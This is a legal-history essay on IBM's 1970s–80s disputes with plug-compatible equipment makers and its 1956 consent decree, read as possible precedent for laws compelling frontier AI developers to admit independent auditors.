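# The IBM plug-compatible cases as a precedent for compelled outside testing of frontier AI models

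## Plug-compatible computers and the question they raise for AI auditing

In the 1970s and 1980s, IBM fought a long series of legal disputes with companies whose equipment plugged into its mainframes, the large computers that banks, airlines and governments used for their records. These plug-compatible manufacturers (PCMs) made disk drives, tape drives, memory and eventually whole processors that a customer could install in place of IBM's own without changing anything else. They needed to know how IBM's machines connected to each other to build this equipment, and much of the legal conflict was about whether IBM had to tell them, and how soon.

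This history is relevant to anyone who wants a law requiring AI developers to admit outside testers. Like IBM, an AI developer controls a system that many others depend on and holds information that outsiders can't easily get. If courts once made IBM give outsiders access, that looks like a precedent.

US courts mostly ruled for IBM. The disputes involving Amdahl and Hitachi, two of the best-known makers of IBM-compatible mainframes, did not produce a ruling that IBM had to let others make products that worked with its own. The obligations IBM accepted came from a consent decree (a court judgment whose terms the parties agreed on), a settlement with the European Commission, and a private arbitration with Fujitsu. This gives advocates of compulsory AI audits a weaker starting point than a line of court victories would, though it may still be a useful one.

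### One family of machines

Before 1964, a customer who outgrew a computer usually had to scrap the programs too. IBM sold several product lines that were incompatible with one another. On April 7, 1964, it launched System/360 to replace them all. According to IBM's own history of the project, System/360 had six processor models covering a fiftyfold range in performance, plus 54 peripherals, the devices for storage, input and printing that attach to the central processor (CPU). Software written for one model ran on the others, so a company could start small and add capacity without rewriting its programs.

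The hardware followed the same principle. Vickers (2008) explains in *A Tale of Two EC Cases* that a disk or tape drive that worked with one System/360 processor also worked with another, because the connections were standard. (Vickers, an Oxford economist, was a very junior member of IBM's team in the European case he writes about.) This gave customers flexibility and IBM longer production runs. It also meant that a company that copied one drive could sell it to owners of machines across the family, and the specifications were clear and easy to obtain, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360*.

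In 1968 Memorex, a California maker of magnetic tape and disk packs, introduced the 630, a plug-compatible version of IBM's 2311 disk drive, according to StorageNewsletter's *History (1968): Memorex Introduces IBM Compatible HDD* (2018). The 2311 held up to 7.25 megabytes on a removable pack. Suppose a customer rented a 2311 on IBM's standard terms, by the month with 30 days' notice. After giving notice, the customer could replace it with a 630 and pay less. The programs would not need to change, because the 630 responded to the processor's signals the same way the 2311 did.

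Rival tape drives cost 25 to 50 percent less than IBM's for equivalent performance, according to ebbemunk.dk's *IBM fighting the Plug-Compatible Manufacturers*, a summary that draws on the court record of one of the lawsuits. IBM's separate pricing of each component helped its rivals, because a customer could replace one component and keep the rest of the IBM system. Judge Schnacke stressed the separate pricing in *In Re IBM Peripheral EDP Devices, Etc* (1979), after a seven-month trial.

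What Memorex needed for this was interface information: the mechanical, electrical and logical facts that make one product work with another. That means things like the shape of the connector, the voltages, and the meaning and timing of each signal. For a drive already on the market, a rival could read the specifications or work the answer out from the drive itself, which is reverse engineering. Neither method is much use for a product that IBM has not yet shipped. "Plug-compatibility requires timely knowledge of plug-hole design," as Vickers puts it, and IBM's policy, by the time the European Commission objected to it in 1980, was to keep interface changes to itself until the first customer received the new product. A rival's engineers therefore started work about when IBM's salesmen started delivering. For one fast disk drive of 1971, IBM expected its competitors to need 12 to 18 months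 to respond. (They announced a competing improvement that August.)

Whole processors came next. Gene Amdahl, System/360's chief architect, left IBM to found his own company, which introduced the 470V/6 in 1975. The Computer History Museum's *Amdahl 470V/6 Computer* lists it at $3.75 million and describes it as smaller, faster and cheaper than IBM's equivalent while running the same software as System/370, the successor to System/360. Customers could now replace IBM's processor and keep their programs and drives.

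Leaving IBM's design altogether was still hard. Moving between compatible machines had become cheap, so moving to an incompatible one looked expensive by comparison, and more so as people wrote more software for the IBM design. This helps reconcile two accounts that seem to conflict. *Interfaces on Trial 2.0* (Band and Katoh, 2011) describes the 1970s as a time when buying a computer system locked the buyer in. Schnacke found in 1979 that an IBM user could replace practically every part of the hardware with a PCM's product. A customer could replace the hardware piece by piece and still own a system whose specifications IBM set.

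### What happened with Amdahl and Hitachi

In December 1980, the European Commission sent IBM a statement of objections, its formal list of charges. Vickers names Amdahl's company and Memorex among the firms behind the seven complaints the Commission took into account. The case ended in August 1984, when IBM gave undertakings, which are promises made to a competition authority in return for suspending or closing a case. The Commission had drafted a decision but never issued it, and Amdahl never got a ruling, in Europe or anywhere else, that IBM had broken the law by withholding interfaces.

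Amdahl did get contracts, signing agreements with IBM on the disclosure of technical information in 1986 and 1996. Former Amdahl employees founded another firm, Platform Solutions, which IBM later sued. In its *Answer, Affirmative Defenses, and Counterclaims to International Business Machines Corporation's Amended Complaint*, Platform Solutions tied the 1986 agreement to IBM's commitment to the European authorities. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, but Platform Solutions had a strong incentive to cite a court order if one had led to the agreement, and it cited the European commitment instead.

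In June 1982 FBI agents surprised a Hitachi engineer who had come to a consulting firm's office in Santa Clara to collect confidential IBM documents. Hitachi had paid $622,000 for the information. It pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport stolen IBM secrets to Japan, and the court fined it $10,000, according to Time's *Hitachi pleads guilty*. IBM also brought a civil suit. Neither case concerned whether IBM owed Hitachi any information. By February 1983 Hitachi said the prospects for settling the civil suit were good, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hitachi says IBM issue may be met out of court*.

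It appears from the record that no US court ruled for or against Amdahl or Itel on a right to interoperate. Vickers covers the main private suits against IBM, which were brought by Control Data, Telex, Memorex, CalComp and Transamerica. The Christian Science Monitor's *Common Market probes antitrust charges against IBM* names Amdahl, Itel and Memorex as complainants in Europe and adds that they were "also involved in the American legal struggles", but it gives no details, and the phrase may apply only to Memorex. Even if Amdahl did sue and then settled, the settlement would not be a precedent.

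### Freedom, obstruction and help

Part of the confusion comes from running together three things that a PCM might ask of the law.

The most modest is freedom to build a compatible product. Nobody may use the law to stop the newcomer, though nobody has to help it. Memorex's 630 needed little more than this. In software, the same freedom depends largely on copyright. Band and Katoh, who disclose that they have spent years as advocates for makers of compatible software, write mostly about this freedom. The European Union's Software Directive of 1991, for example, lets people study how a program behaves as it runs and voids contract terms that forbid them to, but it does not make the program's owner hand over anything.

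A PCM might also want a ban on obstruction, which would address something the dominant firm does. In 1972, for instance, IBM reworked its System/370 computers under a program called SMASH. It moved the disk drive controllers into the central processor and changed some control functions. IBM hoped competitors would find the new arrangement hard to get around, according to ebbemunk.dk. A ban on obstruction might forbid a redesign whose real purpose was to shut rivals out, but it would not require IBM to explain the new design to them.

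A duty to help, which lawyers call a duty to deal, goes further. It legally requires a firm to supply or cooperate with an outsider it would rather refuse. A PCM with this right could demand the interface information for a new machine early enough to use it. IBM accepted something like this duty in Europe in 1984.

These are easy to confuse. A court that lets a company take apart a rival's product has not decided whether the rival must hand over the drawings, and a court can condemn sabotage without finding a duty to cooperate. Only the cases on help are directly relevant to a claim about compulsory AI audits, and the PCMs did worst in those cases.

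### What an AI auditor would be asking for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An independent auditor is an outside person or body that tests such a model, or checks its developer's safety claims, and does not answer to the developer. How much the auditor can learn depends on its access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) and internal activity, or run computations on them. Band and Katoh, writing about software copyright rather than safety testing, use "black-box" in a related sense, for reverse engineering that observes a program from outside.

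Outside testers sometimes need only the freedom to test. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can run the model and examine its internals, much as a rival could put an IBM 2311 disk drive on a workbench. A tester with an ordinary paid account can also learn a good deal about a model on public sale, if the developer's terms of use leave the tester free to run the tests and the developer doesn't obstruct them by closing the account when the results are embarrassing.

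The workbench analogy does not hold for a model that the developer keeps on its own computers. Even in black-box testing, every question the auditor asks is a request for service that the developer can decline. An auditor who needs white-box access, an unreleased model, or the internal records behind a safety claim has nothing to work with until the developer provides it. An auditor whom the developer would rather refuse therefore needs compelled access, meaning access that the owner must give because a law, judgment, binding settlement or award requires it.

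### What kind of precedent

"Precedent" has several meanings, one of which is a binding ruling that later courts must follow. In the US federal system, an appeals court's decisions bind the trial courts in its region, and the appeals court decisions on whether IBM had to help its competitors favored IBM. In 1979, the Ninth Circuit ruled against CalComp, a maker of IBM-compatible peripherals, and held that IBM had no duty to help such companies survive or expand.

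The 1984 IBM undertakings were later used as persuasive precedent, which a court or regulator may weigh but is free to reject. Vickers reports that when the European Commission pursued Microsoft two decades later over interoperability information, the Commission and Microsoft each argued that the undertakings supported its own side. This is a reason to be cautious about what a settlement without a published decision proves.

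The cases also offer an institutional model, an arrangement worth copying whatever its legal force. The obvious candidate is the secured facility, a supervised site where selected Fujitsu staff could read IBM source code and take out only approved interface information. It came out of an arbitration between two companies and binds no one else, but a legislature can draft an audit law without a binding precedent. Legislators need to know whether outsiders can examine valuable secrets without taking them, and the facility is evidence about that because it was actually used.

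Obligations that rest on agreement are also limited because outsiders usually can't enforce them. In 1994 several trade groups and computer-services firms tried to join the proceedings over IBM's 1956 consent decree. In its *Consolidated Opposition of the United States to Motions to Intervene*, the U.S. Department of Justice answered one of them that third parties have no standing to enforce such a decree, citing three earlier IBM cases. So even a rival that had benefited from IBM's promises for decades would have no right to sue to enforce them.

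### The disputes in order

Vickers supplies most of the dates up to 1984.

- 1956: IBM settles a US government antitrust suit with a consent decree, agreeing among other things to sell its machines as well as lease them.
- 1968–1973: Control Data, a maker of powerful mainframes, sues IBM and obtains a large out-of-court settlement.
- 1969–1982: The US government sues again, this time seeking divestiture, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995) recalls. It drops the case after thirteen years.
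- 1973–1975: Telex wins about $260 million in the trial court and loses on appeal.
- 1978–1980: Memorex loses in the trial court, after the jury deadlocks, and again on appeal.
- 1979: CalComp loses its appeal.
- 1979–1983: Transamerica, which had financed PCM equipment, loses before Judge Schnacke and then on appeal.
- 1980–1984: The European Commission brings charges against IBM and settles for undertakings.
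- 1982–1983: The FBI arrests Hitachi employees, IBM sues Hitachi, and Hitachi pleads guilty in the criminal case.
- 1982–1988: IBM accuses Fujitsu of copying its operating software. A 1983 settlement falls apart, IBM asks for arbitration in 1985, and the arbitrators set terms for Fujitsu's access to IBM information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fujitsu to Pay Big Premium for IBM Data*. Hitachi is not covered.
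- From 2006: IBM sues Platform Solutions, which countersues. IBM then buys the company and both sides drop their claims, as InternetNews' *IBM Buys Mainframe Player, Ends Lawsuit* reported. A federal judge later dismisses an antitrust suit by another mainframe rival, T3 Technologies, for lack of standing, according to Courthouse News.
- 2011: IBM settles a second European case, over mainframe maintenance.

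## Private suits in US courts: Telex, CalComp, Memorex and Transamerica

Telex, CalComp, Memorex and Transamerica all sued IBM under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolization. To win, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant held monopoly power, meaning the power to control prices or exclude competition, in a defined market. It also has to show that the defendant got or kept that power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck, and that the plaintiff lost money because competition suffered. A plaintiff who wins collects three times its damages.

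Most of the complaints concerned prices and leases. IBM had cut the prices of equipment that PCMs copied and started offering discounts for one- and two-year leases. It had also changed how its machines connected to each other, and the plaintiffs argued it did this to shut them out. So judges had to decide when a dominant company may change a connection that other companies rely on, and whether it has to explain the new one.

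### Telex

Telex, an Oklahoma company, began selling replacements for IBM tape drives in 1966, with DuPont as its first customer. It already made a tape drive for other computer manufacturers, and engineering a new interface for IBM's machines cost only $42,000, according to the Northern District of Oklahoma's decision in *Telex Corp. v. International Business Machines Corp* (1973). Telex's annual revenue from computer products and services grew from $870,000 in fiscal 1967 to $56.8 million in fiscal 1971.

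Telex sued IBM in January 1972. That summer it asked a federal court in Minnesota, which was handling the pretrial work, to stop IBM from building memory and disk-control circuits into its next processors. The court barred IBM from announcing two of the processors while the judge considered the request. A week later an appeals court lifted the order, because the judge had made no findings on whether Telex was likely to win or would suffer irreparable harm.

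The 2319A disk drive, which IBM announced in September 1970, came up in all four cases and is a good example of a changed interface. On IBM's earlier machines, disk drives plugged into a control unit, a separate cabinet that managed communication between the drives and the processor. For the System/370 Model 145, IBM offered an adapter inside the processor that did the control unit's job, and the 2319A plugged into that adapter.

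The drive itself was mostly old equipment. IBM took a cabinet from its 2314 line that held four drives, removed one, and offered the remaining three as a unit. The judges in the Tenth Circuit's *Telex Corporation v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1975), the appeal in the case, described the 2319A as the functional equivalent of three 2314 drives except for the way it connected. The monthly rentals were very different, though:

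| | Older equipment | 2319A with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Control function | $1,420 | $550 |
| Three disk drives | $1,455 | $1,000 |
| Total | $2,875 | $1,550 |

A customer who chose the new arrangement paid 46 percent less. The rent for each drive fell from $485 to $333, about $100 below Telex's price, and IBM still expected a profit of more than 20 percent. No competitor had yet duplicated the new connection, so a Model 145 owner who wanted to use the adapter had to rent the drives from IBM.

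Judge Christensen heard the case for 29 days without a jury and ruled for Telex in September 1973. He found that IBM had monopolized the market for equipment that plugged into its processors. He condemned the 2319A; the 2319B, a similar drive for older machines; two long-term leasing plans; and IBM's memory prices. IBM had set up task forces to study its competitors, including how badly various price cuts would hurt Telex and Memorex. Christensen treated this as evidence that IBM meant to suppress them.

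The judge had no objection to the adapter. He found that building the control function into the processor was a real technical advance that also cut costs. He condemned only the 2319A's price and the reason for it. So even in the one trial that a PCM won, the judge accepted that IBM could redesign the connection.

Christensen put Telex's losses at $117.5 million, including $70 million for lost market share, and trebled them to reach an award of $352.5 million. In November he cut the award to $259.5 million by subtracting $31 million from the losses before trebling. He made most of the deduction because Telex owed part of its market position to trade secrets it had taken from IBM. His figures for market share and for some of the trade secrets were approximations, and he did not explain how he reached them.

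The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Oklahoma, reversed the award in January 1975 because it thought Christensen had defined the market too narrowly. He had counted only peripherals that plugged into IBM processors, a market in which IBM had naturally started with a 100 percent share. The appeals judges held that the market had to include any product customers could reasonably substitute, and that a drive built for one maker's computers could be adapted to another's at little expense.

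Telex had supplied some of the evidence for this. After RCA decided to leave the computer business, Telex marketed a tape drive, originally designed for IBM machines, to owners of RCA machines. Its chairman had also offered to adapt Telex equipment to other manufacturers' computers at no cost to the buyer. If all peripherals counted, IBM looked much less dominant. IBM put its share at 45.6 percent for tape and 30.3 percent for disks and memory, and the judges quoted an earlier decision that a monopoly seems to require more than half of the market.

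This reasoning was a problem for the whole PCM industry, because the cheaper it was to adapt to an interface, the harder it became to argue that IBM's control of the interface gave it a monopoly. Christensen had worried about this too. At a hearing in October 1973, after his first ruling, he told IBM that if he was wrong about the market, "you did what you had a right to do."

The appeals judges also rejected the trial judge's view of IBM's conduct. This part of the ruling didn't depend on market definition, because they assumed for the sake of argument that IBM had monopoly power. They noted that most of IBM's competitors already offered long leases, that IBM's reduced prices still returned a profit of about 20 percent, and that everyone in the industry studied the competition. They wrote that a company that had won its customers through research needed "some room to move" when firms selling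 copies of its products began taking those customers away.

The court also ruled against Telex over how it had obtained some of its information. Telex had hired IBM employees who knew about unreleased products. Christensen found that one of them, Jack James, had copied large amounts of confidential material for Telex and passed it information while IBM was still paying him. Howard Gruver had run IBM's work on the control unit for a new tape drive called Aspen. With his help, Telex had a copy of the unit ready by November 1971, ten or eleven months sooner than it could have without him. John Clemens had managed the engineering of IBM's Merlin disk system. Telex promised him a $500,000 bonus if it delivered its own version to a customer before November 30, 1972.

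The Tenth Circuit upheld the finding that Telex had misappropriated trade secrets. It reduced IBM's compensation from $20.9 million to $17.5 million and left $1 million in punitive damages in place. Telex would have been free to buy an Aspen once it went on sale and take it apart, but it had to pay for taking a head start it was not entitled to. Telex had gone into the appeal with a $259.5 million judgment in its favor and ended up owing $18.5 million.

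### CalComp

Before it was overturned, Telex's victory encouraged other companies to sue IBM. CalComp did so sixteen days after Christensen's first ruling, and Transamerica and Memorex followed within a few months.

CalComp had entered the disk business in 1969 by acquiring Century Data Systems. It reverse-engineered IBM devices, which saved it much of what IBM had spent on research, and sold similar ones for less. It claimed $306 million in damages after trebling. A jury heard evidence for 54 days, but in February 1977 the trial judge granted IBM a directed verdict, taking the case away from the jury on the ground that CalComp's evidence could not support a verdict in its favor.

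The Justice Department, which had its own antitrust suit against IBM at the time, filed a brief in CalComp's appeal arguing that a jury should decide a case this complicated and this dependent on motive. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, writing in *California Computer Products, Inc. v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1979) that neither complexity nor the amount of evidence saves a plaintiff's case if the evidence is weak.

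CalComp complained mainly about IBM's price cuts, including those on the 2319A. The judges held that even a monopolist may respond to lower-priced competition by cutting its own prices, as long as the new prices are still substantially profitable. IBM had been losing its disk business quickly, and CalComp's chairman had testified that IBM had no choice but to react.

CalComp said it could not legally begin copying the 2319A until IBM shipped the first one, because IBM did not reveal what a compatible drive had to do before then. It also objected that IBM's later processors came with optional built-in disk controls, which prevented CalComp from selling a replacement for the control function on those machines. It called the design changes "technological manipulation" that did not improve performance.

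The evidence on this point went against CalComp, and some of it came from CalComp's own witnesses. A separate control unit needed its own cabinet, frames, power supply and cabling. An IBM witness testified that newer circuits had made the control function about ten times smaller, so it could fit inside the processor and IBM could pass the savings on to customers. CalComp's chairman agreed that customers saved floor space, which is expensive in a computer room. The judges treated a product that performed the same function at a lower cost as a better product.

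The Ninth Circuit's most important holding for a claim to access was that IBM, even if it was a monopolist, could redesign its products to make them more attractive to buyers and was "under no duty to help" CalComp or other peripheral makers survive or expand. The court added that IBM did not have to give rivals disk products to examine and copy, or limit its own development to make their products easier to sell. On this view, the antitrust laws did not guarantee PCMs even the finished drives they took apart.

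This is a stronger ruling for IBM than the one in Telex, because the judges assumed that IBM had monopoly power in plug-compatible disk equipment and still ruled for it. A future plaintiff therefore could not get around the decision by defining the market better. CalComp had also complained that having to wait for the first shipment put it at a disadvantage, and the court said that IBM did not have to make CalComp's business easier.

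The ruling, however, concerned a redesign that worked. Nobody at the trial contradicted the evidence that integration saved money, and there was substantial evidence that it also improved the performance of some models. The judges did not have to consider a change that made the product no better, or made it worse. Their general test left room for such a case, since it held that a monopolist's otherwise lawful acts are illegal if they unreasonably restrict competition.

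### Memorex

Memorex directly challenged IBM's policy of withholding interface information until the first customer shipment. It argued that competitors needed the information when IBM announced a product, and offered to take it under some kind of license. Both sides accepted that Memorex could study the machine once customers had it, so they disagreed only about the months between announcement and first shipment.

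The trial lasted 80 days. The jury couldn't agree, and in 1978 Judge Samuel Conti granted IBM a directed verdict.

The parties agreed that an interface was "a shared boundary which enables transfer of information" according to a set format, sequence, timing and encoding. It could be hardware, software or a combination. Memorex compared it to an electric plug and a wall socket. IBM replied that the comparison was too simple, and Conti agreed. You can learn very little about an appliance from the shape of its plug, but the details Memorex wanted would have revealed valuable information about the design of IBM's products.

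That made it possible to treat the interface as a trade secret. In 1974 the US Supreme Court had decided that states may protect trade secrets even for inventions that a patent might not cover, partly because this protection encourages people to invent. The Court also made clear that a trade secret gives no protection against reverse engineering. IBM argued that Memorex should rely on reverse engineering, using the maintenance manuals that IBM distributed with each machine. IBM did not publish interface descriptions as such, and engineers pieced them together from the manuals.

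IBM also said it needed the delay to recover its development costs, and Conti accepted this. "Depriving IBM of its lead time would remove its incentive to invent", he wrote. He made this sweeping statement without asking whether a shorter delay, or a license fee of the kind Memorex seemed to have in mind, would have preserved enough of the incentive.

Conti also had narrower reasons. Memorex had cited no legal authority for early disclosure and had not shown that PCMs were unable to compete without it. Its replacements for IBM products made money, its engineers were getting faster at copying those products, and new companies kept entering the business. Conti also found Memorex's damages evidence too speculative to support a verdict, so the company would have lost even if he had agreed with it about interfaces.

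Memorex had also conceded that no company in the industry, Memorex included, was more open about its interfaces than IBM. This concession was damaging, since it is hard to present a normal business practice as anticompetitive. But it doesn't quite settle the matter because, as the Ninth Circuit noted in CalComp's case, conduct that is reasonable for other firms is not necessarily reasonable for a monopolist. A small company that withholds its interfaces mostly inconveniences its own customers, but an entire industry had to wait when IBM withheld its interfaces.

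Memorex also raised the 2319A. IBM had considered another plan, called Apricot, that would have kept the existing interface of the 2314 drives. Memorex's expert thought Apricot was better but acknowledged that IBM had sound engineering reasons for its choice. Conti said that a court should not choose between two designs when engineers can defend either one.

He also doubted that the change had hurt anyone. Memorex and the other PCMs had never attached their disk drives at the point where IBM changed the interface. They sold a drive and a control unit together and plugged the combination into the processor's channel, its general-purpose data connection. Memorex would have had to do new work under either plan. An IBM expert testified that he had duplicated the new interface in six and a half person-weeks.

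Memorex also failed in its challenge to a larger redesign that IBM announced in August 1972. IBM's New Attachment Strategy put the control electronics common to all disk drives in the processor or a separate box, and the electronics specific to one kind of drive in the first cabinet in a row of drives. Customers could then buy a new generation of drives without needing an entirely new control unit, and each control device could handle 32 drives, up from eight. Memorex preferred an approach that would have changed fewer interfaces, but Conti found IBM's at least as justifiable and probably superior.

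The Ninth Circuit affirmed in three short paragraphs in *Memorex Corporation v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1980). The judges wrote that they could not distinguish the case from CalComp's, and they did not discuss interface disclosure. A lawyer who wants appellate authority against a duty to disclose therefore has to rely mainly on what the court had said in CalComp about helping rivals. Conti discussed lead time and trade secrets in more detail, but a trial judge's reasoning doesn't bind other courts.

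### Transamerica

Transamerica, a leasing company, had bought plug-compatible equipment from Telex and another manufacturer to rent out, and it blamed IBM when the rents were lower than it had planned. Judge Schnacke, who decided the case in 1979, thought harder than the other judges about when a design change should be illegal.

Schnacke first supposed that IBM had kept changing the System/360 interfaces so often that PCMs could not afford to keep adapting, with no purpose or effect except to keep them out. He said he would not hesitate to call that predatory. He said much the same about a company that altered the connection between its computers and remote terminals so that its own terminals kept working and everyone else's failed.

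Writing a rule that covered these cases without penalizing honest engineering was harder. A court could end its inquiry once the company showed a genuine engineering dispute about whether its design was better, roughly as Conti had done with the 2319A. Schnacke thought this gave monopolists too much protection, because a company could use a superior product to force customers to buy something else. A court could also judge the designers' intent, but people usually have several reasons for a design, and if one bad reason were enough to condemn it, companies would become afraid to improve their products.

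The judge chose the general test that the Ninth Circuit had recently adopted and applied it to product design. Under that test, a monopolist's design choice is illegal if it is "unreasonably restrictive of competition". A court should weigh the design's effects on competitors and consumers, and how much the design resulted from desirable technical creativity. It should also consider the company's intent, mainly because what the company's own people expected at the time is useful evidence of the design's likely effects.

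IBM's Aspen tape drive passed easily. Its new interface effectively prevented PCMs from attaching their copies of the previous model, because adapting them would have cost too much. But the interface had fewer wires and connectors, carried more diagnostic information and was less vulnerable to electrical noise. It also eliminated the need for a bulky separate switching device. For the Mandan tape drive, IBM had added five wires and removed two, and a qualified engineer could adapt to the change in an hour.

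The 2319A was a harder case. Schnacke found that IBM had dropped the Apricot plan mainly because PCMs could quickly have matched its familiar interface. The design IBM chose moved some electronics into the space left by the missing fourth drive, which changed the connection to the processor. "With Mallard IBM bought itself some time", he wrote, using the project's internal name. Customers rented this equipment and it soon became obsolete, so delaying the PCMs could take away much of their profit from copying it.

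IBM won on this point under Schnacke's test, though it would probably have lost if the test had been intent. The new design saved space in a cramped processor, shortened the cables and put a diagnostic panel closer to the drives, and Schnacke considered it superior on the evidence he had. The change also did PCMs little harm. IBM meant the 2319A as an interim product, and PCMs were busy selling more profitable equipment to owners of older machines. Telex had a backlog of orders that lasted until November 1973. A PCM could still attach its own drives and control unit through the processor's channels. Schnacke wrote that ruling against IBM would amount to "punishment for intent alone".

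The one design that failed the test was the byte multiplexor channel, which connected slower equipment to IBM's smallest System/370 processors, the Models 115 and 125. IBM had planned for it to carry 50,000 characters a second, fast enough for the tape drives that PCMs sold, which ran at 30,000. When the head of IBM's computer division asked about removing the channel, the engineer in charge replied that this wasn't feasible. He said he would like to look into reducing its speed, which would make it impossible to attach devices such as these tape drives.

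The channel that IBM announced ran at 29,000 characters a second.

IBM blamed an engineering problem with its virtual storage system, but Schnacke found no evidence from the time that such a problem existed. IBM had made its own product less attractive, and the only purpose and effect of the change was to keep competitors out. He concluded that this would have violated section 2 if IBM had held monopoly power.

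The condition was decisive because the judge did not find that IBM had monopoly power. He then ruled that slowing the channel couldn't count as an attempt to monopolize. He saw nothing unfair in a company without a monopoly refusing to make it as easy as possible for others to copy or compete with its products. Transamerica's damages calculations, which ranged from $43.3 million to $87.7 million before trebling, were also too speculative.

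Transamerica appealed, but the Ninth Circuit affirmed the judgment for IBM in *Transamerica Computer Company, Inc. v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1983), so IBM paid no damages for any of these design changes. Schnacke's conclusion about the slowed channel was not necessary to that judgment, so it is at most persuasive precedent.

### What was left for an outsider to argue

An outsider could still argue obstruction after these cases, because Schnacke had described conduct that would be illegal for a monopolist, and IBM had come close to it with a real product. The comparable case today would be an AI developer that degraded its service solely to defeat outside testing. Even then, the tester would have to bring its complaint under competition law, and would need evidence like the engineer's reply to show that the developer had no other reason.

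The courts that heard these appeals did not accept a general duty to disclose, and the Second Circuit reached a similar conclusion about the photography industry in *Berkey Photo, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Company* (1979). Berkey had accused its competitor Kodak of misusing a monopoly by introducing a new camera and film system without giving rivals advance notice, and had won $81.4 million at trial. The Second Circuit rejected the idea that Kodak owed its rivals such notice. It reversed almost the entire award and ordered a new trial, as Fierstein recounts in *Land Joins the Fray*.

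The appeals judges did rule against Kodak over one project it had worked on jointly with another company. The two had agreed not to disclose the project, and the judges held that this promise violated section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements between companies. So a company that keeps its own plans secret is in a safer position than two companies that agree to keep a secret together.

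One justice objected even to this limited exception. Dissenting when the Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1980, he wrote that he found it "difficult to fathom" how a law meant to foster competition could make one competitor reveal a new product to another before putting it on the market. He thought that if the Sherman Act did require "predisclosure", the Supreme Court should be the one to announce it. The Court has since said more about when a company may refuse to deal with a rival, and an outsider suing now would have to start from those later decisions.

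Conti refused Memorex partly because PCMs were managing well enough without early disclosure, since they could buy the finished machine, study it and sell a profitable copy. Someone who wants to examine an AI model that its developer has never released cannot do this, and could argue that Conti's reason does not apply. This may be an outsider's most promising argument, but it addresses only one of his reasons. CalComp's broader rule that a company has no duty to help its rivals also did not depend on how well those rivals were doing.

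## The US government's cases: the 1956 decree and the 1969 suit

A 1956 order in a government antitrust suit already required IBM to equip certain outsiders when the private plaintiffs tried and failed to win a court order making IBM help them. IBM had agreed to the 1956 order, so no judge ever decided whether the law required it.

The government sued IBM in January 1952 over tabulating machines, which processed data punched into cards. It alleged that IBM had about 90 percent of the US market and protected its position by refusing to sell its machines. Because IBM only leased them, used-machine dealers had nothing to buy. The lease charge included repairs, which left little work for independent repairers. Customers couldn't attach anything to a leased machine without IBM's consent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Statement of Issues* (1995). IBM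 could also cancel the lease without notice if a customer experimented with the machine. The government alleged that IBM used this power to get control of any inventions that resulted.

Computers were replacing tabulating machines by the time the two sides negotiated. The complaint didn't cover computers, and IBM wanted to leave them out of the settlement. The government feared this would make "the decree obsolete before it is operative", and IBM eventually agreed to include computers. Judge Edelstein entered the decree on January 25, 1956, before hearing any testimony and without any admission by IBM.

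### What IBM had to provide

The main purpose of the decree was to create a market in used IBM machines. IBM had to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, at prices that bore a commercially reasonable relationship to the rent. But a used machine isn't worth much if only its maker can repair it. The decree, U.S. District Court, S.D. New York's *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), therefore also ordered IBM to supply parts, training and documents:

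| What IBM had to provide | Who could claim it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts | Owners and repair businesses | Reasonable, nondiscriminatory prices, while IBM had the parts for its own leased machines |
| Repair training equivalent to that of IBM's engineers | Repairers and distributors, except anyone working for a manufacturer | At cost, for five years |
| The repair manuals and diagrams IBM gave its own repair staff | Owners, and anyone eligible for the training | At cost |
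| Operating manuals and diagrams | Buyers and lessees, for their own machines | Free or at cost |
| Manufacturing drawings and specifications, for tabulating equipment only | Companies with licenses to IBM's patents | At cost, for five years |

IBM gave up much more on tabulating machines, the older technology, than on computers. A licensee who couldn't build a tabulating machine from the drawings could ask IBM to explain further. A company that wanted to build computers could license IBM's patents but had no right to see how IBM made the machines.

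The decree also barred IBM from making customers say what they used a machine for, or from forbidding experiments, alterations and attachments. IBM could only guard against interference that would substantially raise its maintenance costs. These terms protected lessees as well as buyers, so a customer could experiment on a machine that IBM still owned. A customer who pays to use an AI model is in a somewhat similar position, and a comparable order would stop the developer from banning tests in its terms of use. However, the lessee had the machine on its own premises, and the experimentation clause did not oblige IBM to explain what was inside.

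The decree gave the government the broadest access to IBM, closer to an audit than anything the repairers got. On reasonable notice, Justice Department officials could read any of IBM's records and interview its staff about matters covered by the decree. They had to keep what they learned confidential, except in enforcement proceedings or where the law required disclosure.

The 1956 decree's patent clauses let IBM have an independent auditor inspect a licensee's confidential records to check its royalty payments. The auditor could tell IBM only how much the licensee owed.

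### How the decree covered interfaces

The duty to disclose interface information came from the decree's clauses on manuals, although the decree does not use the word "interface". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 1995 memorandum on the 1969 case, IBM complied with these clauses partly by giving the information to customers who bought its computers, including makers of compatible equipment. Memorex's engineers had worked from manuals like these. A maker of compatible mainframes had a claim to the information as a customer, because it had bought an IBM mainframe.

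The Department stated that the decree did not require IBM to disclose anything before it delivered the computer, and that IBM could change its interfaces whenever it liked. The decree did not forbid changes IBM made to eliminate competition from compatible products. So it would not have given Memorex the early disclosure that Judge Conti refused.

The clause on repair manuals also covered only documents that IBM already gave its own repair staff. An auditor with the same right could ask an AI developer for its existing documentation, but couldn't make the developer run a new test or write up something it had never recorded.

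By 1995 the two sides also disagreed about whether the decree covered software. IBM argued that it didn't cover operating systems, since little software had existed in 1956. The Department replied that a computer can't work without an operating system, and that if the decree left software out, IBM could escape it by moving functions from hardware into software. As recently as August 1993, IBM had told the Department that it treated software as if the decree covered it. Drafters of an AI audit law should expect similar arguments once the technology no longer fits the law's definitions.

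### Independent repairers and auditors

Field engineers from the manufacturers started most independent computer-repair companies, according to *The New ISNI* (Katz, 1999). Katz was a lawyer for Independent Service Network International (ISNI), a trade group these companies formed in 1985. The repair companies and the manufacturers were on friendly terms at first, because every machine a manufacturer sold was another machine for the repair companies to service.

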